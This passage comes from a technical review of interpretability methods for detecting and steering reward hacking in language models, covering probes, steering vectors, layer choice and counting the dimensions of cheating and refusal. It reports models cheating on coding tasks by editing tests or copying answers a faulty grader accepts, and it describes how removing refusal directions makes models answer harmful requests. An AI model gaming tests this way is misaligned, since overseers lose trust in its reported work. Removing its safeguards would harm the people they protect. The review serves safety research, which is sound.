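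*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared logistic regression with the difference in means on one eight-billion-parameter model. For detection on unfamiliar data, logistic regression scored slightly higher for deception (a best AUROC of 0.72 against 0.70) and for recognising high-stakes situations (0.77 against 0.74). The difference in means scored higher for sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, with 0.88. These gaps are small next to the gap between test sets, so the choice of formula seems to matter less than the choice of examples. On one set of deceptive dialogues, nearly every probe scored above 0.95, and on another the best scored 0.71.

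Two probes can also look more different than they are. Their similarity is usually measured by the cosine, which is the dot product of their directions after each is scaled to length 1. It is 1 if the directions coincide, 0 if they are at a right angle and −1 if they are opposite. Two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine of −0.8, so they appear to be near opposites. But if the first input has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 0.01, the second hardly affects either score, and the two probes rank examples in much the same way.

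*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a weighted cosine that takes this into account by replacing each dot product *a*·*b* with *a*ᵀΣ*b*, which gives little weight to numbers that barely vary. In the example above, the weighted cosine is 0.83. The paper's activations had 8,192 numbers but varied along fewer than a hundred directions. Across its truthfulness probes, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one kind of data worked on another, while the plain cosine explained 56%. A low plain cosine between two cheating directions is therefore weak evidence that they detect different things.

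### Sparse autoencoder features and a classifier

Wilhelm and colleagues add several steps before the classifier. They first train sparse autoencoders, without labels, on activations from both the cheating and the ordinary versions of each model. In the usual design, an autoencoder computes features *z* = ReLU(*Ah* + *a*) from an activation *h*, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and then reconstructs the activation as *Dz* + *d*. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps most features at zero. Each column of *D* is a direction, and researchers hope each one represents something a person can recognise.

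The team trains a separate autoencoder, with 8,000 features, for each of the last four layers. They rescale every feature to the same mean and spread, compress the features with PCA, and fit a logistic regression to tell the two versions apart. They average the classifier's probabilities for each token over the answer or the reasoning, then over the layers, and count the whole answer as a hack if the average is at least 0.5.

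This pipeline may detect cheating well, but it does not produce a cheating direction. A feature contributes nothing until its input rises above zero, so the final score is not a projection of the activation onto any fixed vector. Compressing the features with PCA also mixes them together again, which loses much of the interpretability that sparse autoencoders are meant to provide. In most layers, accuracy was higher with 64 or 256 components than with two. This isn't evidence that cheating needs 64 dimensions, because PCA keeps the components that vary most, which need not be the ones that distinguish cheating. The paper doesn't compare its pipeline with a plain probe on the raw activations, so we can't tell how much the autoencoders contribute.

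### A vector optimised to change what the model writes

All of these methods start from recorded activations. Meek and colleagues also tried starting from the text they wanted the model to write. They froze the model, inserted an adjustable vector at one layer, and tuned the vector until the model was less likely to write a cheating sentence and more likely to write an honest one.

Each of the 108 examples that survived their filters consists of the latest user message, the model's reasoning up to a cheating sentence, and the cheating sentence itself. The researchers pair it with six sentences of their own, in which the model refuses to cheat and commits to handing in an honest attempt. If *p*ₖ is the probability that the model gives to the *k*th token of a sentence, the losses are:

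- −Σ log *p*ₖ for an honest sentence, which falls as the sentence becomes likelier;
- −Σ log(1 − *p*ₖ) for a cheating sentence, which falls as its tokens become less likely.

They minimise the sum of max(0, loss − 5)² over all sentences, so they stop optimising a sentence once its loss falls below 5. For an honest sentence, a loss below 5 means the model gives the exact wording a probability of at least e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. For a cheating sentence, three tokens with a probability of 0.9 each would exceed the limit, because each adds 2.3 to the loss. Without the limit, the vector could keep improving on a few easy sentences until the model's writing became incoherent.

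The vector starts out random and takes 25 training steps. The team trains one version by adding it to the activations and another by capping the projection on it, so that each version suits its intended use. This is the method's main attraction, and in the team's tests the added version reduced cheating at least as well as any other vector. However, the method trains the vector to make six particular sentences more likely. There may be many ways to do that, and the result need not match the direction the model uses when it cheats. For tasks with nothing to hand in, the team had better results with a new vector trained on sentences that only refuse to cheat.

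### Comparing sentences within one rollout

The difference-in-means direction that Meek and colleagues use is more elaborate than the basic formula. They begin by averaging the activations of all tokens in each sentence-sized piece of reasoning, so that long sentences count no more than short ones. In each rollout, they take the mean over the sentences labelled as hacking and subtract the mean over the rest of the reasoning. Averaging these differences over rollouts gives the hack vector:

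*v*_hack = average over rollouts of (mean of hacking sentences − mean of all other sentences)

They compute a decline vector, *v*_decline, in the same way from sentences in which the model openly declines to cheat. They then scale both vectors to length 1, subtract the decline vector from the hack vector, and rescale the result to length 1. The final direction, *u*, points towards cheating, and −*u* points towards declining.

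Comparing sentences within a rollout removes whatever stays the same throughout it, such as the programming problem and the instructions. Suppose that some number in the activations depends mainly on the problem. In rollout A it is 10 in ordinary sentences and 12 in hacking ones, and in rollout B, which is on a different problem, it is 0 and 2. Each rollout has 100 sentences, of which 90 are hacking in A and 10 in B. If we pool all the sentences, the hacking average is 11 and the ordinary average is 1, a difference of 10. Within each rollout the difference is only 2. The other 8 arises because most of the hacking sentences come from rollout A.

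Giving each rollout equal weight also prevents one long rollout from dominating, although a rollout with a single hacking sentence then counts as much as one with fifty. The hack vector comes from 19 rollouts, so a few noisy ones could noticeably affect it. Scaling before subtracting similarly keeps the longer vector from dominating the result. If the hack vector were four times as long as the decline vector, subtracting without scaling would give a result close to the hack vector itself.

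The comparison can't remove things that change along with cheating during a rollout. Hacking and declining sentences both tend to come just before the model acts. The hacking and declining vectors have a cosine of 0.35, and subtracting one from the other cancels the component they share. To identify this component, the team computed another difference-in-means vector, between tokens 20 to 60 places before the end of a stretch of reasoning and tokens more than 200 places before the end. They left out stretches that contained hacking or declining, and matched the two groups of tokens for how far into the reasoning they were. The resulting vector has a cosine of 0.63 with the shared component, which suggests that much of the shared component represents being about to act. The same vector has a cosine of −0.24 with *u*, so the subtraction did not entirely remove the representation of being about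 to act.

The same method works for other contrasts. The team gave the model a written set of rules against cheating and collected 141 rollouts in which it cited them. They then subtracted the activations for the rest of the reasoning from those for the passages that cited a rule. They left out the rules' code names so that the vector would not just represent those names.

### Everyday sentence pairs

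Wu and Tang use 60 pairs of everyday sentences for each concept instead of examples of cheating on code. One pair for the shortcut concept concerns a support desk that measures how many tickets it closes. The speaker plans to close tickets without fixing anything in one sentence and to fix the underlying problem in the other. The direction is the difference between the two sentences' last-token activations, averaged over the pairs.

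Using these paired sentences removes some confounds that Meek and colleagues have to work around. The sentences contain no code, tests or tool calls, so a direction built from them can't be a detector for edited test files. Pairing them also controls for subject and length. But, as with other ready-made examples, the activations come from a model that is reading about cheating rather than doing it.

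On the 20 pairs reserved for validation, the shortcut sentence scored higher than its partner in every pair, for each concept and at every layer tested. With so few pairs, a direction that was right only 86% of the time would still get all 20 right about once in twenty attempts. The reserved pairs may also share habits of wording with the other pairs. In all three shortcut examples printed in the paper, the bad sentence contains "so I can" and the good one contains "so I should". A direction that picked up on such habits could do well on more sentences by the same writers. Those habits would less easily explain why the direction also separated code rollouts so well, so the rollout test is much stronger evidence than the sentence test.

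Neither approach is clearly better. Meek and colleagues compute their direction from the behaviour itself, but they use few rollouts on one kind of task, labelled by an imperfect judge. Wu and Tang's direction comes from cleaner contrasts but is further from the behaviour. A useful experiment would be to compute both directions in the same model and compare how they rank the same rollouts.

### Reading a direction as words

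A direction is a list of thousands of numbers, and we can't interpret it just by looking at them. One way to interpret it is to find which words it would make the model more likely to write. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which does this.

The method measures how a small change to an activation at one layer affects the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. For small changes the effect is approximately linear, so a matrix called the Jacobian can describe it. Averaging this matrix over many positions in a thousand ordinary texts gives *J*, which describes the typical effect across contexts. To interpret a direction *u*, we compute *Ju* and multiply it by the matrix the model uses to turn final-layer activations into token scores. The highest-scoring tokens are those that *u* most strongly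 pushes the model towards writing, now or later.

Meek and colleagues read their vectors in this way, translating the tokens that were not in English:

| Vector | Among the highest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|
| *u*, towards cheating | "gimm", "disguised", "trick", "disguise", "sinister", "cunning" |
| −*u*, towards declining | Chinese words for "confirm", "corroborate", "correct" and "continue" |
| Component shared by the hack and decline vectors | "anyway", "hopefully", "fake", "workaround", markers for the end of a text |
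| Citing the rules against cheating | "Compliance", "disclaimer", a Chinese word for "refuse" |
| Optimised vector, added version | the digits 1 to 4 |
| Optimised vector, capped version, away from cheating | "effected", "chiefly", fragments of punctuation |

The words for *u* are encouraging because the lens had no access to the cheating labels. If *u* mainly represented Python syntax or the end of a paragraph, we would expect different words. The words for *u* barely changed when the team removed the part of *u* that represents being about to act. The rule-citing vector gives a different list that fits it equally well, so the lens doesn't return words about trickery for every vector.

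But a list like this is easy to over-interpret, because the model has a huge vocabulary and a reader sees only the top few tokens and tends to notice the ones that fit. Meek and colleagues treat the exercise as qualitative. "Trick" is also not specific to cheating on tests. The paper that introduced the lens also reports it, along with "secretly", in a model trained to write malicious code. The direction might represent trickery in general, or the kind of language the model uses to discuss it, since the sentences used to build the direction are about trickery. "Fake" and "workaround" appear in the component shared with declining, so the subtraction that produced *u* may have removed part of the model's representation of cheating as well as the urge to finish.

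The lens is limited to concepts that a single token can express, and there is probably no such token for "return the expected answer when the input matches a test". It also describes only the effect of small changes to activations on ordinary text, whereas steering makes larger changes in the middle of a programming task.

That last limit may help explain why the optimised vectors are unreadable even though they change behaviour. The vectors are trained only to make certain sentences more likely at 108 particular points in coding rollouts. A vector could do this through effects that depend on those contexts and largely cancel out over a thousand unrelated texts. Meek and colleagues suggest instead that optimisation finds a new route through activation space without combining existing concepts. Under either explanation, a vector can influence cheating without yielding readable words, and finding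 such words is not enough to show that a vector influences cheating.

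## Choosing the layer and the token position

A model with 64 layers that writes 80,000 tokens produces about five million activations in one rollout, and researchers must choose which to use. Their choice affects how well a direction detects cheating and limits what they can learn from it about when the model settles on a cheat.

### Running a layer sweep

In a layer sweep, researchers run the model on a set of labelled examples and record activations at many layers. They compute a separate direction at each layer, use it to score held-out examples, and compare the AUROCs. Meek and colleagues did this at every fourth layer from 3 to 63, giving 16 directions. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, swept over token positions as well. They studied how reasoning models decide whether to call an external tool, such as a search engine. At every fourth layer,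 they trained a separate probe for each of nine token positions, from just before the model starts reasoning to just after it stops.

Researchers should choose the layer on data that they don't use for the final test, because the best of many scores is partly luck. If no layer carried any information about cheating, and we tried 16 unrelated probes on eight cheating and eight honest examples, each AUROC would be 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. The highest of the 16 would typically be about 0.76. With a hundred examples of each kind, it would be about 0.57. Real layers are not independent, since each one only adds to the residual stream, and this reduces the effect but does not remove it.

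In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied whether a small model's yes-or-no answer is fixed before it writes out its reasoning. They chose each layer by its AUROC on the same 500 test questions they used for the reported score. This probably inflates the results only slightly with 500 questions, but the inflation could be large with a handful of rollouts.

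Studies of cheating usually have only a handful of rollouts for choosing a layer. Meek and colleagues used eight validation rollouts and picked layer 35, a little over halfway through the model. Each rollout contains many sentences, but they share a problem and a line of thought, so the researchers might have picked another layer with a different eight rollouts. They kept the test tasks separate, so an unlucky choice of layer would make their final results worse rather than falsely better.

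The best layer also depends on what the direction has to separate. The team chose layer 35 because it best distinguished sentences that pursue a cheat from sentences that decline one. A monitor mostly has to distinguish cheating from ordinary reasoning, and the team measured that separation too but did not use it to choose the layer. They used layer 35 for all their other vectors, including the optimised ones, which makes the methods easier to compare, although some might have worked better at another layer.

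### Where cheating is readable

Beigi and colleagues found that different abilities could be read at different layers. Their main model has 48 layers. They could read its assessment of whether a solution is correct near layer 22, its prediction of whether flawed tests would accept the solution near layer 28, and its representation of how to exploit the tests near layer 34. These signals appeared in the same order during training, at about steps 22, 43 and 96, each a few steps before the same ability showed up in the model's answers to direct questions. Sustained cheating began only at about step 164.

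The sweep shows where each signal is readable, but not whether later layers use the earlier signals. It therefore suggests, but doesn't establish, a pipeline in which the model judges correctness, then predicts the tests' verdict, then plans the exploit. The team computed their vectors at step 200 and applied them unchanged to earlier versions of the model, so the dates mark when activations began to line up with the step-200 directions. An earlier version could have represented the same thing along a different direction. When choosing a layer for interventions, the team looked for a high AUROC and, as a sensible guard against a chance peak, similar results at neighbouring layers.

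Wu and Tang used layers between 60% and 75% of the way through their models. They could not use their 20 validation pairs to choose among these layers, because every layer classified all of them correctly. To score a rollout, they averaged its activations over these layers and projected the average onto the shortcut direction. This avoids picking one layer, but it works well only if the layers represent shortcuts in roughly the same way. Later layers may also have more influence on the average, since activations tend to grow in magnitude as each layer adds to them.

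These results all come from layers between roughly 45% and 75% of the model's depth. Activations in the last layers are closest to the choice of the next token, so a probe there may depend more on the words the model is about to write.

### Testing whether layers share a direction

High AUROCs at many layers do not show that the layers share a direction, because each layer has its own probe. To test for a shared direction, we can compute the cosine between the directions at different layers, or train a probe at one layer and apply it unchanged to activations from another. AUROC suits the second test because it is unaffected by any overall shift or rescaling of the scores between layers.

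For the difference in means, there is an exact relation between layers. Layer 30's activation is layer 20's activation plus everything that the layers in between have added, so

*v*₃₀ = *v*₂₀ + Δ,

where Δ is the difference between what those layers add on average in cheating and in honest examples. Neighbouring layers will therefore tend to have a high cosine simply because little has been added between them. This shows that the signal persists, but the layers are not independent witnesses to it.

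The same relation explains why directions with a low cosine can still represent the same concept. Suppose *v*₂₀ is (2, 0) and the intervening layers add a difference of (0, 4), perhaps because they have started to compute the wording of the cheat. Then *v*₃₀ is (2, 4), and its cosine with *v*₂₀ is only 0.45. But the first number still differs by 2, so a probe trained at layer 20 will work just as well at layer 30, provided the intervening layers do not make that number noisier.

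Noise can also lower the cosine. Suppose each estimated direction is the true direction plus a random error of equal length. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the errors in two separate estimates will be nearly perpendicular to each other and to the true direction, so two estimates of the same direction would have a cosine of about 0.5. Before interpreting a cosine of 0.5 between layers, researchers should split their rollouts in half and measure the cosine between two estimates from a single layer. They should also compute the two layers' directions from different halves, because estimates from the same rollouts share some errors and can look too similar.

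A probe can fail a transfer test between layers even when the concept is the same, because the model can copy information from one set of dimensions to another. To check for this, researchers could train a separate probe at each layer and compare how the probes rank the same rollouts. They could also map the layer-20 direction through the intervening layers, much as the Jacobian lens does, and compare the result with the direction at layer 30.

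*Steering Away From Shortcuts* describes its cheating direction as "distributed across layers rather than localized", and found that steering had to act on several layers at once to suppress cheating effectively. Each layer may have a different direction, or the layers may share one direction, with later layers writing back what an earlier intervention removed. The cross-layer tests would help distinguish these explanations. In another model, however, Meek and colleagues greatly reduced cheating by steering at layer 35 alone.

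### Which tokens to read

A probe at the last token of the prompt could warn of cheating before the model writes anything, but it can only identify which prompts tend to produce cheating. A model computes the same activations each time it reads the same prompt, and its attempts differ only because it samples each new token at random from the probabilities it has computed. If it attempts one problem 16 times and cheats in eight, the activation at the last prompt token is identical in all 16 attempts, so no probe there can separate the eight cheating attempts from the others.

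Wu and Tang describe the shortcut score for each rollout as coming from the prompt's last token. Their training method compares 16 rollouts of the same prompt and penalises those that score above the group's average. Taken literally, their description would mean that all 16 have the same score and none are penalised. The penalty did change what the models learned, so the scores presumably come from tokens that the models wrote.

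Beigi and colleagues avoid the problem by putting a finished solution in the prompt, followed by a question about it. They read the activations at the last token of the question, just before the model answers. The activations can then differ between cheating and honest solutions to the same task. They chose this setup so that the probe would not simply detect whichever exploit the model was writing at that stage of training. However, this means they observe the model while it judges a program rather than while it writes one.

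The simplest approach is to average the projection over all the tokens in a rollout, which reduces noise but can hide a brief event. Suppose the projection is 0 throughout an 80,000-token rollout except in one 50-token passage, where it is 10. The average is about 0.006, which could easily be lost among other differences between rollouts, while the peak is 10. Meek and colleagues average within sentences when they compute their direction, a compromise that keeps short events visible without depending on single tokens.

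The peak projection in a rollout tends to rise with the rollout's length. If the projections were independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the highest of 100 would typically be about 2.5 and the highest of 80,000 about 4.3. A long honest rollout could therefore look more suspicious than a short cheating one, so a fair comparison of peaks has to use windows of the same length.

### When the signal appears

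Meek and colleagues tested whether the average or the peak projection better predicts cheating. For each tool call, they took the projections over a fixed number of reasoning tokens just before it and added either their average or their peak to a simple predictor of whether the call would write a cheat. The predictor already used the turn number, the length of the earlier reasoning and the number of earlier submissions. The peak was consistently more informative, which fits the brief spikes they had noticed before cheats.

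They also aligned 40 cheating rollouts at the first edit that implemented a cheat and plotted the projection over the preceding turns. At least 30 of these rollouts came from the sets used to fit the direction and choose the layer, so this plot is weaker evidence than their comparison of the last 128 reasoning tokens, which used held-out rollouts. The direction comes from sentences about cheating, so some spikes may mark places where the model is writing about a cheat, which a monitor that reads the text could also catch.

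Activations also change as a model approaches any action, so researchers who compare tokens just before a cheat with much earlier ones could mistake this general change for a sign of cheating. The team's vector for being about to act separated tokens near the end of a stretch of reasoning from much earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.74 on the validation rollouts, compared with 0.56 for a probe given only each token's position in the reasoning. To avoid this mistake, the team also looked at turns that end in an honest submission. In both honest and cheating turns, activations move along the about-to-act vector as the tool call gets closer, but they move differently along the part of the cheating direction that is perpendicular to it.

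Wilhelm and colleagues found that the timing depends on the model. They limited reasoning to 64, 128, 256 or 512 tokens and averaged their classifier's probability of cheating over blocks of 64 tokens:

| Model | Probability of cheating over the reasoning |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | High early, then gradually falls |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rises markedly towards the end |
| Falcon3-7B, trained on 5% or 10% cheating examples | Rises late |
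| Falcon3-7B, trained on higher proportions | More even throughout |

The patterns were similar across reasoning lengths, although a limit of 64 tokens fills only one block and so can't show change over the course of the reasoning. A monitor that reads only the end of the reasoning would suit Qwen better than Llama. But because the classifiers learned to distinguish two versions of each model, the curves may show when the versions' writing is easiest to tell apart, which may not be when the model decides to cheat. The late rise in Qwen resembles the spikes that Meek and colleagues saw in a much larger Qwen model, but the tasks and methods are too different for this to count as a replication.

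### Does the model commit to cheating while reading the prompt?

Before writing its first token, a model processes the whole prompt, a stage called prefill. *Steering Away From Shortcuts* subtracted its cheating direction only during prefill, which reduced cheating from 7.8% of tasks to 3.8%. Subtracting it throughout the rollout reduced cheating to 1.0%. The thesis infers that the model's commitment to cheat is encoded mainly during prefill.

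A small arithmetic experiment seems to contradict this. A half-billion-parameter model had to work out long sums, and each prompt included a wrong answer that a faulty grader would accept. During training, the model learned to copy that answer. A probe at the last prompt token barely predicted which attempts would copy it (AUROC 0.565), whereas probes on the tokens the model wrote were almost perfect. The experimenter concluded that whether the model copies is determined while it writes.

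Both conclusions go further than the evidence. In the arithmetic experiment, every prompt gave the model the same opportunity to copy the answer. If the model was about equally likely to copy on each prompt, a probe at the last prompt token would score close to 0.5 even if the activations there represented that likelihood perfectly. The low score shows that the probe could not use differences between prompts to predict copying, but this doesn't establish that whether the model would copy was still undetermined at the end of the prompt.

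The inference from steering fails for another reason. Changing the prompt's activations affects the whole rollout, because each layer stores information about every prompt token during prefill and attention uses it whenever the model writes a new token. Suppose a model would decide to cheat only after 5,000 tokens of reasoning, when it attends to an instruction to pass all the tests. Steering during prefill could prevent that decision by changing how the model represents the instruction. Rewriting the instruction can also reduce cheating, as stricter prompts did for GPT-5 on ImpossibleBench, but that doesn't show that GPT-5 decides whether to cheat while reading the prompt.

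*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* provides better evidence that the prompt stage matters. During training, it penalised changes in the model's token predictions on the prompt but left the response unconstrained. Cheating stayed below 3% on three tasks where ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%. Steering on the prompt also combined low cheating with high accuracy better than steering on the response did. The strongest evidence is that swapping prompt activations between models could transfer cheating or reduce it. These results suggest that training changes how a model represents the task and that this change contributes to cheating. However, a model could represent the task as "make the tests pass" without having decided how to do so.

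Studies of other decisions suggest that the answer depends on the task. Esakkiraja and colleagues used a probe to predict whether a model would call a tool before it wrote any reasoning, with an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on both sets of questions. The AUROC dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was nearly perfect by the end. But the model's choice depends largely on whether the prompt offers a suitable tool, so the probe may have been detecting whether one was available.

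Cox and colleagues had similar success with three of their four tasks, but on logical deduction the AUROC was only 0.69 to 0.88. They suggest that models work out these answers during the reasoning, since this was the task where reasoning helped accuracy most. The results for individual models fit this explanation less well. Reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy by 24 percentage points, yet its answers were the easiest to predict in advance. Gemma 2 2B's answers were the hardest to predict, even though it gained nothing from reasoning. Weaker models may be partly guessing on these questions, and a probe cannot predict a random guess. Cheating on a contradictory test is probably more like logical deduction than like tool calls, because a model may discover the contradiction only after working on the problem for some time.

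Steering experiments on these decisions don't establish when the model makes them either. Esakkiraja and colleagues computed their vector from activations just before the reasoning but added it both during prefill and while the model wrote. Cox and colleagues added theirs at every token the model wrote, including the final answer. They acknowledge that this may simply have biased the choice of answer, and suggest stopping the intervention before the final answer.

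A more direct way to find when the model commits to cheating is to pause a rollout at several points and sample many continuations from each. Suppose 40% of continuations cheat when the model starts from the end of the prompt, 45% when it starts 5,000 tokens into its reasoning, and 95% when it starts just after one particular sentence. The prompt would then explain much of the tendency to cheat, but the model would have committed at that sentence. If a direction represents commitment, the projection onto it should also rise at that sentence. If it represents the tendency, the projection at the end of the prompt should be higher for prompts that lead to more cheating.

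## Counting the dimensions

A difference in means or a two-class probe always gives one vector, even if cheating changes the activations in fifty independent ways. The single direction that most studies of cheating report is therefore no evidence that cheating has only one. Wu and Tang report three directions only because they chose three concepts, and each concept could involve more dimensions than its one vector covers.

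We can just as easily overcount the dimensions. If we compute a separate direction for each of ten ways of cheating, random errors will make the ten vectors differ slightly, so they will span ten dimensions even if all ten ways share a single direction. To count the dimensions properly, we need a method that could have given a different answer and a comparison with what chance alone would produce.

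### Comparing vectors from many contexts

One method starts by computing a difference-in-means vector for each of many contexts, such as different problems or different ways of cheating. If the vectors all point roughly the same way, one direction describes them well. To measure this, researchers use PCA to find perpendicular directions and calculate how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along each. As with paired differences, they shouldn't subtract the average vector first.

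The participation ratio turns these amounts, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, into an effective number of dimensions:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Variances of 8, 1 and 1 give 10² / (64 + 1 + 1), or about 1.5 effective dimensions, because most of the variation lies along one direction. Three variances of 1 give 3² / 3, or 3 effective dimensions.

Noise inflates the participation ratio. Suppose that 20 contexts share one direction, and that each estimated vector is this direction plus a random error of equal length, nearly perpendicular to the other errors. PCA then gives a value of about 21 for the main direction and about 1 for each of 19 others. The participation ratio is 40² / (21² + 19), or about 3.5, although the true number of dimensions is 1.

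To help correct this, we can randomly reassign the labels "cheating" and "honest" within each context and recompute the vectors. Only the errors then remain, and PCA finds a value of about 1 in each of 20 directions. Only one of the original values, 21, is clearly larger than this, so we count one dimension.

Existing data could support a rough version of this test. Meek and colleagues average 19 vectors, one per rollout, to get their hack vector, and the spread of those 19 vectors would show how much the average leaves out. *U-Space* holds out one of its 33 ways of cheating at a time to test whether the rest are enough to recognise it. But it has only about three pairs for each way of cheating, so 33 separate vectors would be very noisy.

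### Removing a direction and retraining the probe

Another method is to train a probe, remove its direction from every activation, train a new probe on what is left, and repeat. The researcher stops when the new probe does no better on held-out examples than a probe trained on shuffled labels, and counts the directions removed.

The count depends heavily on which direction the researcher removes. Consider the four rollouts from the earlier example of a readable but unused number, in which either number alone separates the cheating rollouts from the honest ones:

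| Rollout | Activation | After removing the second number | After removing the difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, cheats | (1, 3) | (1, 0) | (−0.4, 0.2) |
| B, cheats | (2, 3) | (2, 0) | (0.4, −0.2) |
| C, honest | (−1, −3) | (−1, 0) | (0.4, −0.2) |
| D, honest | (−2, −3) | (−2, 0) | (−0.4, 0.2) |

If the probe uses only the second number, removing its direction leaves the first number, and a new probe still separates the classes perfectly, which suggests two dimensions. If we instead remove the difference in means, which points along (1, 2), A becomes identical to D and B to C. No probe can then separate the classes, which suggests one dimension.

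For any two-class data, removing the difference in means makes the two class averages equal. Logistic regression's first training step from zero weights follows that difference, so it is also zero. Because the loss is convex, no other weights do better, and the new probe fails on the training data however many dimensions originally carried information about cheating. This failure is therefore almost no evidence about the number of dimensions.

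A more informative version uses different kinds of cheating for the two steps. We could compute a direction from rollouts where the model edits the tests, remove that direction from the activations in rollouts where it memorises the answers, and train a new probe on the resulting activations. If the new probe works, at least some of the information about memorised answers lies outside the test-editing direction.

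### Removing more and more directions from a running model

Neither of these methods shows how many dimensions the model uses. To find out, researchers can remove one direction while the model runs, then two, then three, and measure how often it cheats each time. Suppose cheating falls from 40% of rollouts to 15% with one direction removed and to 5% with two. If removing a third makes no difference, two dimensions would account for most of the effect of this set of directions. The remaining 5% might depend on directions the researchers never found.

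Removing more directions also damages the model more in general, and a model that can no longer write working code will pass fewer tests by cheating. Each step therefore needs a control that removes the same number of directions. Random directions are a weak control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random plane contains on average only 2/4,096 (about 0.05%) of a vector's squared length, so removing it changes almost nothing. Directions computed from shuffled labels are better, because they tend to lie where activations vary. Directions for an unrelated ability, such as solving the problem correctly, are better still.

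### Refusal as a test case

Researchers have studied the dimensions of refusal much more thoroughly than those of cheating. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that removing one direction stopped most refusals of harmful requests, but they treated all harmful requests as one class.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* separates refusals into 11 categories. Some concern safety, such as requests for help with crimes, and others concern questions that are incomplete or ask for something the model can't do. For each category, the paper computes a direction as the difference in mean activations between 32 prompts the model should decline and 32 harmless ones. In the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the cosines between these directions are mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few pairs are close to perpendicular. As a rough guide, 11 vectors with a cosine of 0.5 between every pair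 have a participation ratio of about 3.1.

Even these cosines may exaggerate what the categories have in common, because most of the directions were computed by subtracting the average of the same pool of harmless prompts. If two category averages and the harmless average were unrelated points, all equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle. The two directions would be sides of that triangle, 60° apart, so their cosine would be 0.5. A study of several kinds of cheating would have the same problem if it compared them all with one set of honest rollouts.

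The interventions suggest a simpler structure than the cosines do. Adding any of the 11 directions made the models refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often, with about the same trade-off between the two. The choice of direction mainly changed how the models refused, for example by citing a policy or by asking for missing details. The paper describes this as a single control knob. But when the researchers removed the safety direction, the models still refused about 30 to 50% of the requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories suppressed refusal much more broadly. One direction may therefore be enough to turn refusal up or down, but only if it is computed from varied enough examples.

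An analysis with sparse autoencoders suggests that the categories share a core of features, and that each category adds others that reflect its topic or style. The shared core would explain why directions for different categories can have a low cosine similarity and still push the model towards refusing.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searches for further directions by optimisation rather than averaging. It describes refusal partly with cones. A cone contains every mixture of a few directions with positive weights, but not their opposites. A cone suits refusal better than a subspace because adding the opposite of a refusal direction should make a model comply.

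The paper also tests whether these directions work independently. Perpendicular directions may not be independent, because removing one at an early layer can change the projection on the other at a later layer. The paper therefore looks for pairs of directions where removing either one barely changes the projection on the other. In the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, it found a direction that is independent of the usual difference in means in this sense. It then searched for more directions, each independent of all the earlier ones. Removing any one of several such directions made the model answer harmful requests significantly more often than removing a random direction did.

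This is good evidence that refusal depends on more than one direction, but it doesn't give an exact number. The effect weakened as the search continued, which may mean that the model has only a few independent directions or that the search became harder as constraints accumulated.

In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (ICML workshop, 2026), Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues represent each category of refusal as a plane. They give the model the same request twice, once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to follow safety policies strictly, and subtract one set of activations from the other. They repeat this for many requests in a category and find the main components of the differences. Before comparing categories, they remove two components that closely track whether the model answers "REFUSE" or "COMPLY", then keep the next two.

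The overlap between two planes is the average of two squared cosines. The first cosine is the highest between any direction in one plane and any direction in the other, and the second is between the remaining perpendicular directions in each plane. Identical planes score 1, and planes that share one direction but are otherwise perpendicular score 0.5. The average overlap between refusal categories was 0.67 in Llama 3 8B, 0.33 in Mistral 7B and 0.27 in Gemma 2 9B. For random planes it was about 0.0005, as expected from the number of dimensions. The categories therefore share a good deal, even without the components that track the final decision. Removing one category's plane also changed the model's decisions about other categories.

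However, the paper doesn't show that each category has two dimensions. Sharma and colleagues chose two because it was the smallest number that captured the structure they were interested in, and higher numbers had larger side effects. They report that one dimension had weaker effects, but this doesn't contradict the earlier result that one direction is enough. As they describe the method, they subtract the difference in means before looking for components. This cancels the effect of the two instructions' wording, which is the same in every pair, but it also means that their first component is a different direction from the difference in means, which Arditi and colleagues removed.

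### The plane of cheating and declining

Meek and colleagues come closest to counting the dimensions of cheating itself. Their hack and decline vectors, each measured from the rest of the model's reasoning, have a cosine of 0.35, which corresponds to an angle of about 70°. Any two such vectors span a plane, so how they lie within it is more informative than the plane's existence.

If we scale both vectors to length 1, their sum points along what they share, and their difference, which is perpendicular to the sum, points along what separates them. Each vector has a component of length 0.82 along the shared direction and 0.57 along the separating one, so about 68% of its squared length is shared and 32% distinguishes cheating from declining.

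A plane therefore describes the reasoning better than a line does. If ordinary reasoning is at (0, 0), hacking sentences are roughly at (0.57, 0.82) and declining sentences at (−0.57, 0.82), where the first coordinate is the separating direction and the second is the shared direction. Ordinary reasoning is midway between the other two on the separating direction, so a sentence about sorting a list would get the same score there as one where the model is about to act but has not settled on cheating or declining. The two sentences would have different scores on the shared direction.

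The shared direction is largely about something other than cheating, so this doesn't make cheating two-dimensional. The shared direction has a cosine of 0.63 with the vector for being about to act, so that vector accounts for about 40% of its squared length. The remaining 60% could include pressure to finish, noise, or part of the representation of cheating that also appears when the model rejects a cheat. The vector for being about to act accounts for only about 6% of the squared length of the separating direction.

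Meek and colleagues also plot their data in a different plane from that of the hack and decline vectors. Their plane contains the separating direction and the vector for being about to act, and about 55% of the second vector's squared length lies outside the hack–decline plane. Together, these vectors span three dimensions, and the team chose only one of the three to distinguish cheating from declining. They intervene along one direction at a time and did not set out to count dimensions. They suggest that later work could remove a "more nuanced subspace".

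### Three abilities behind cheating

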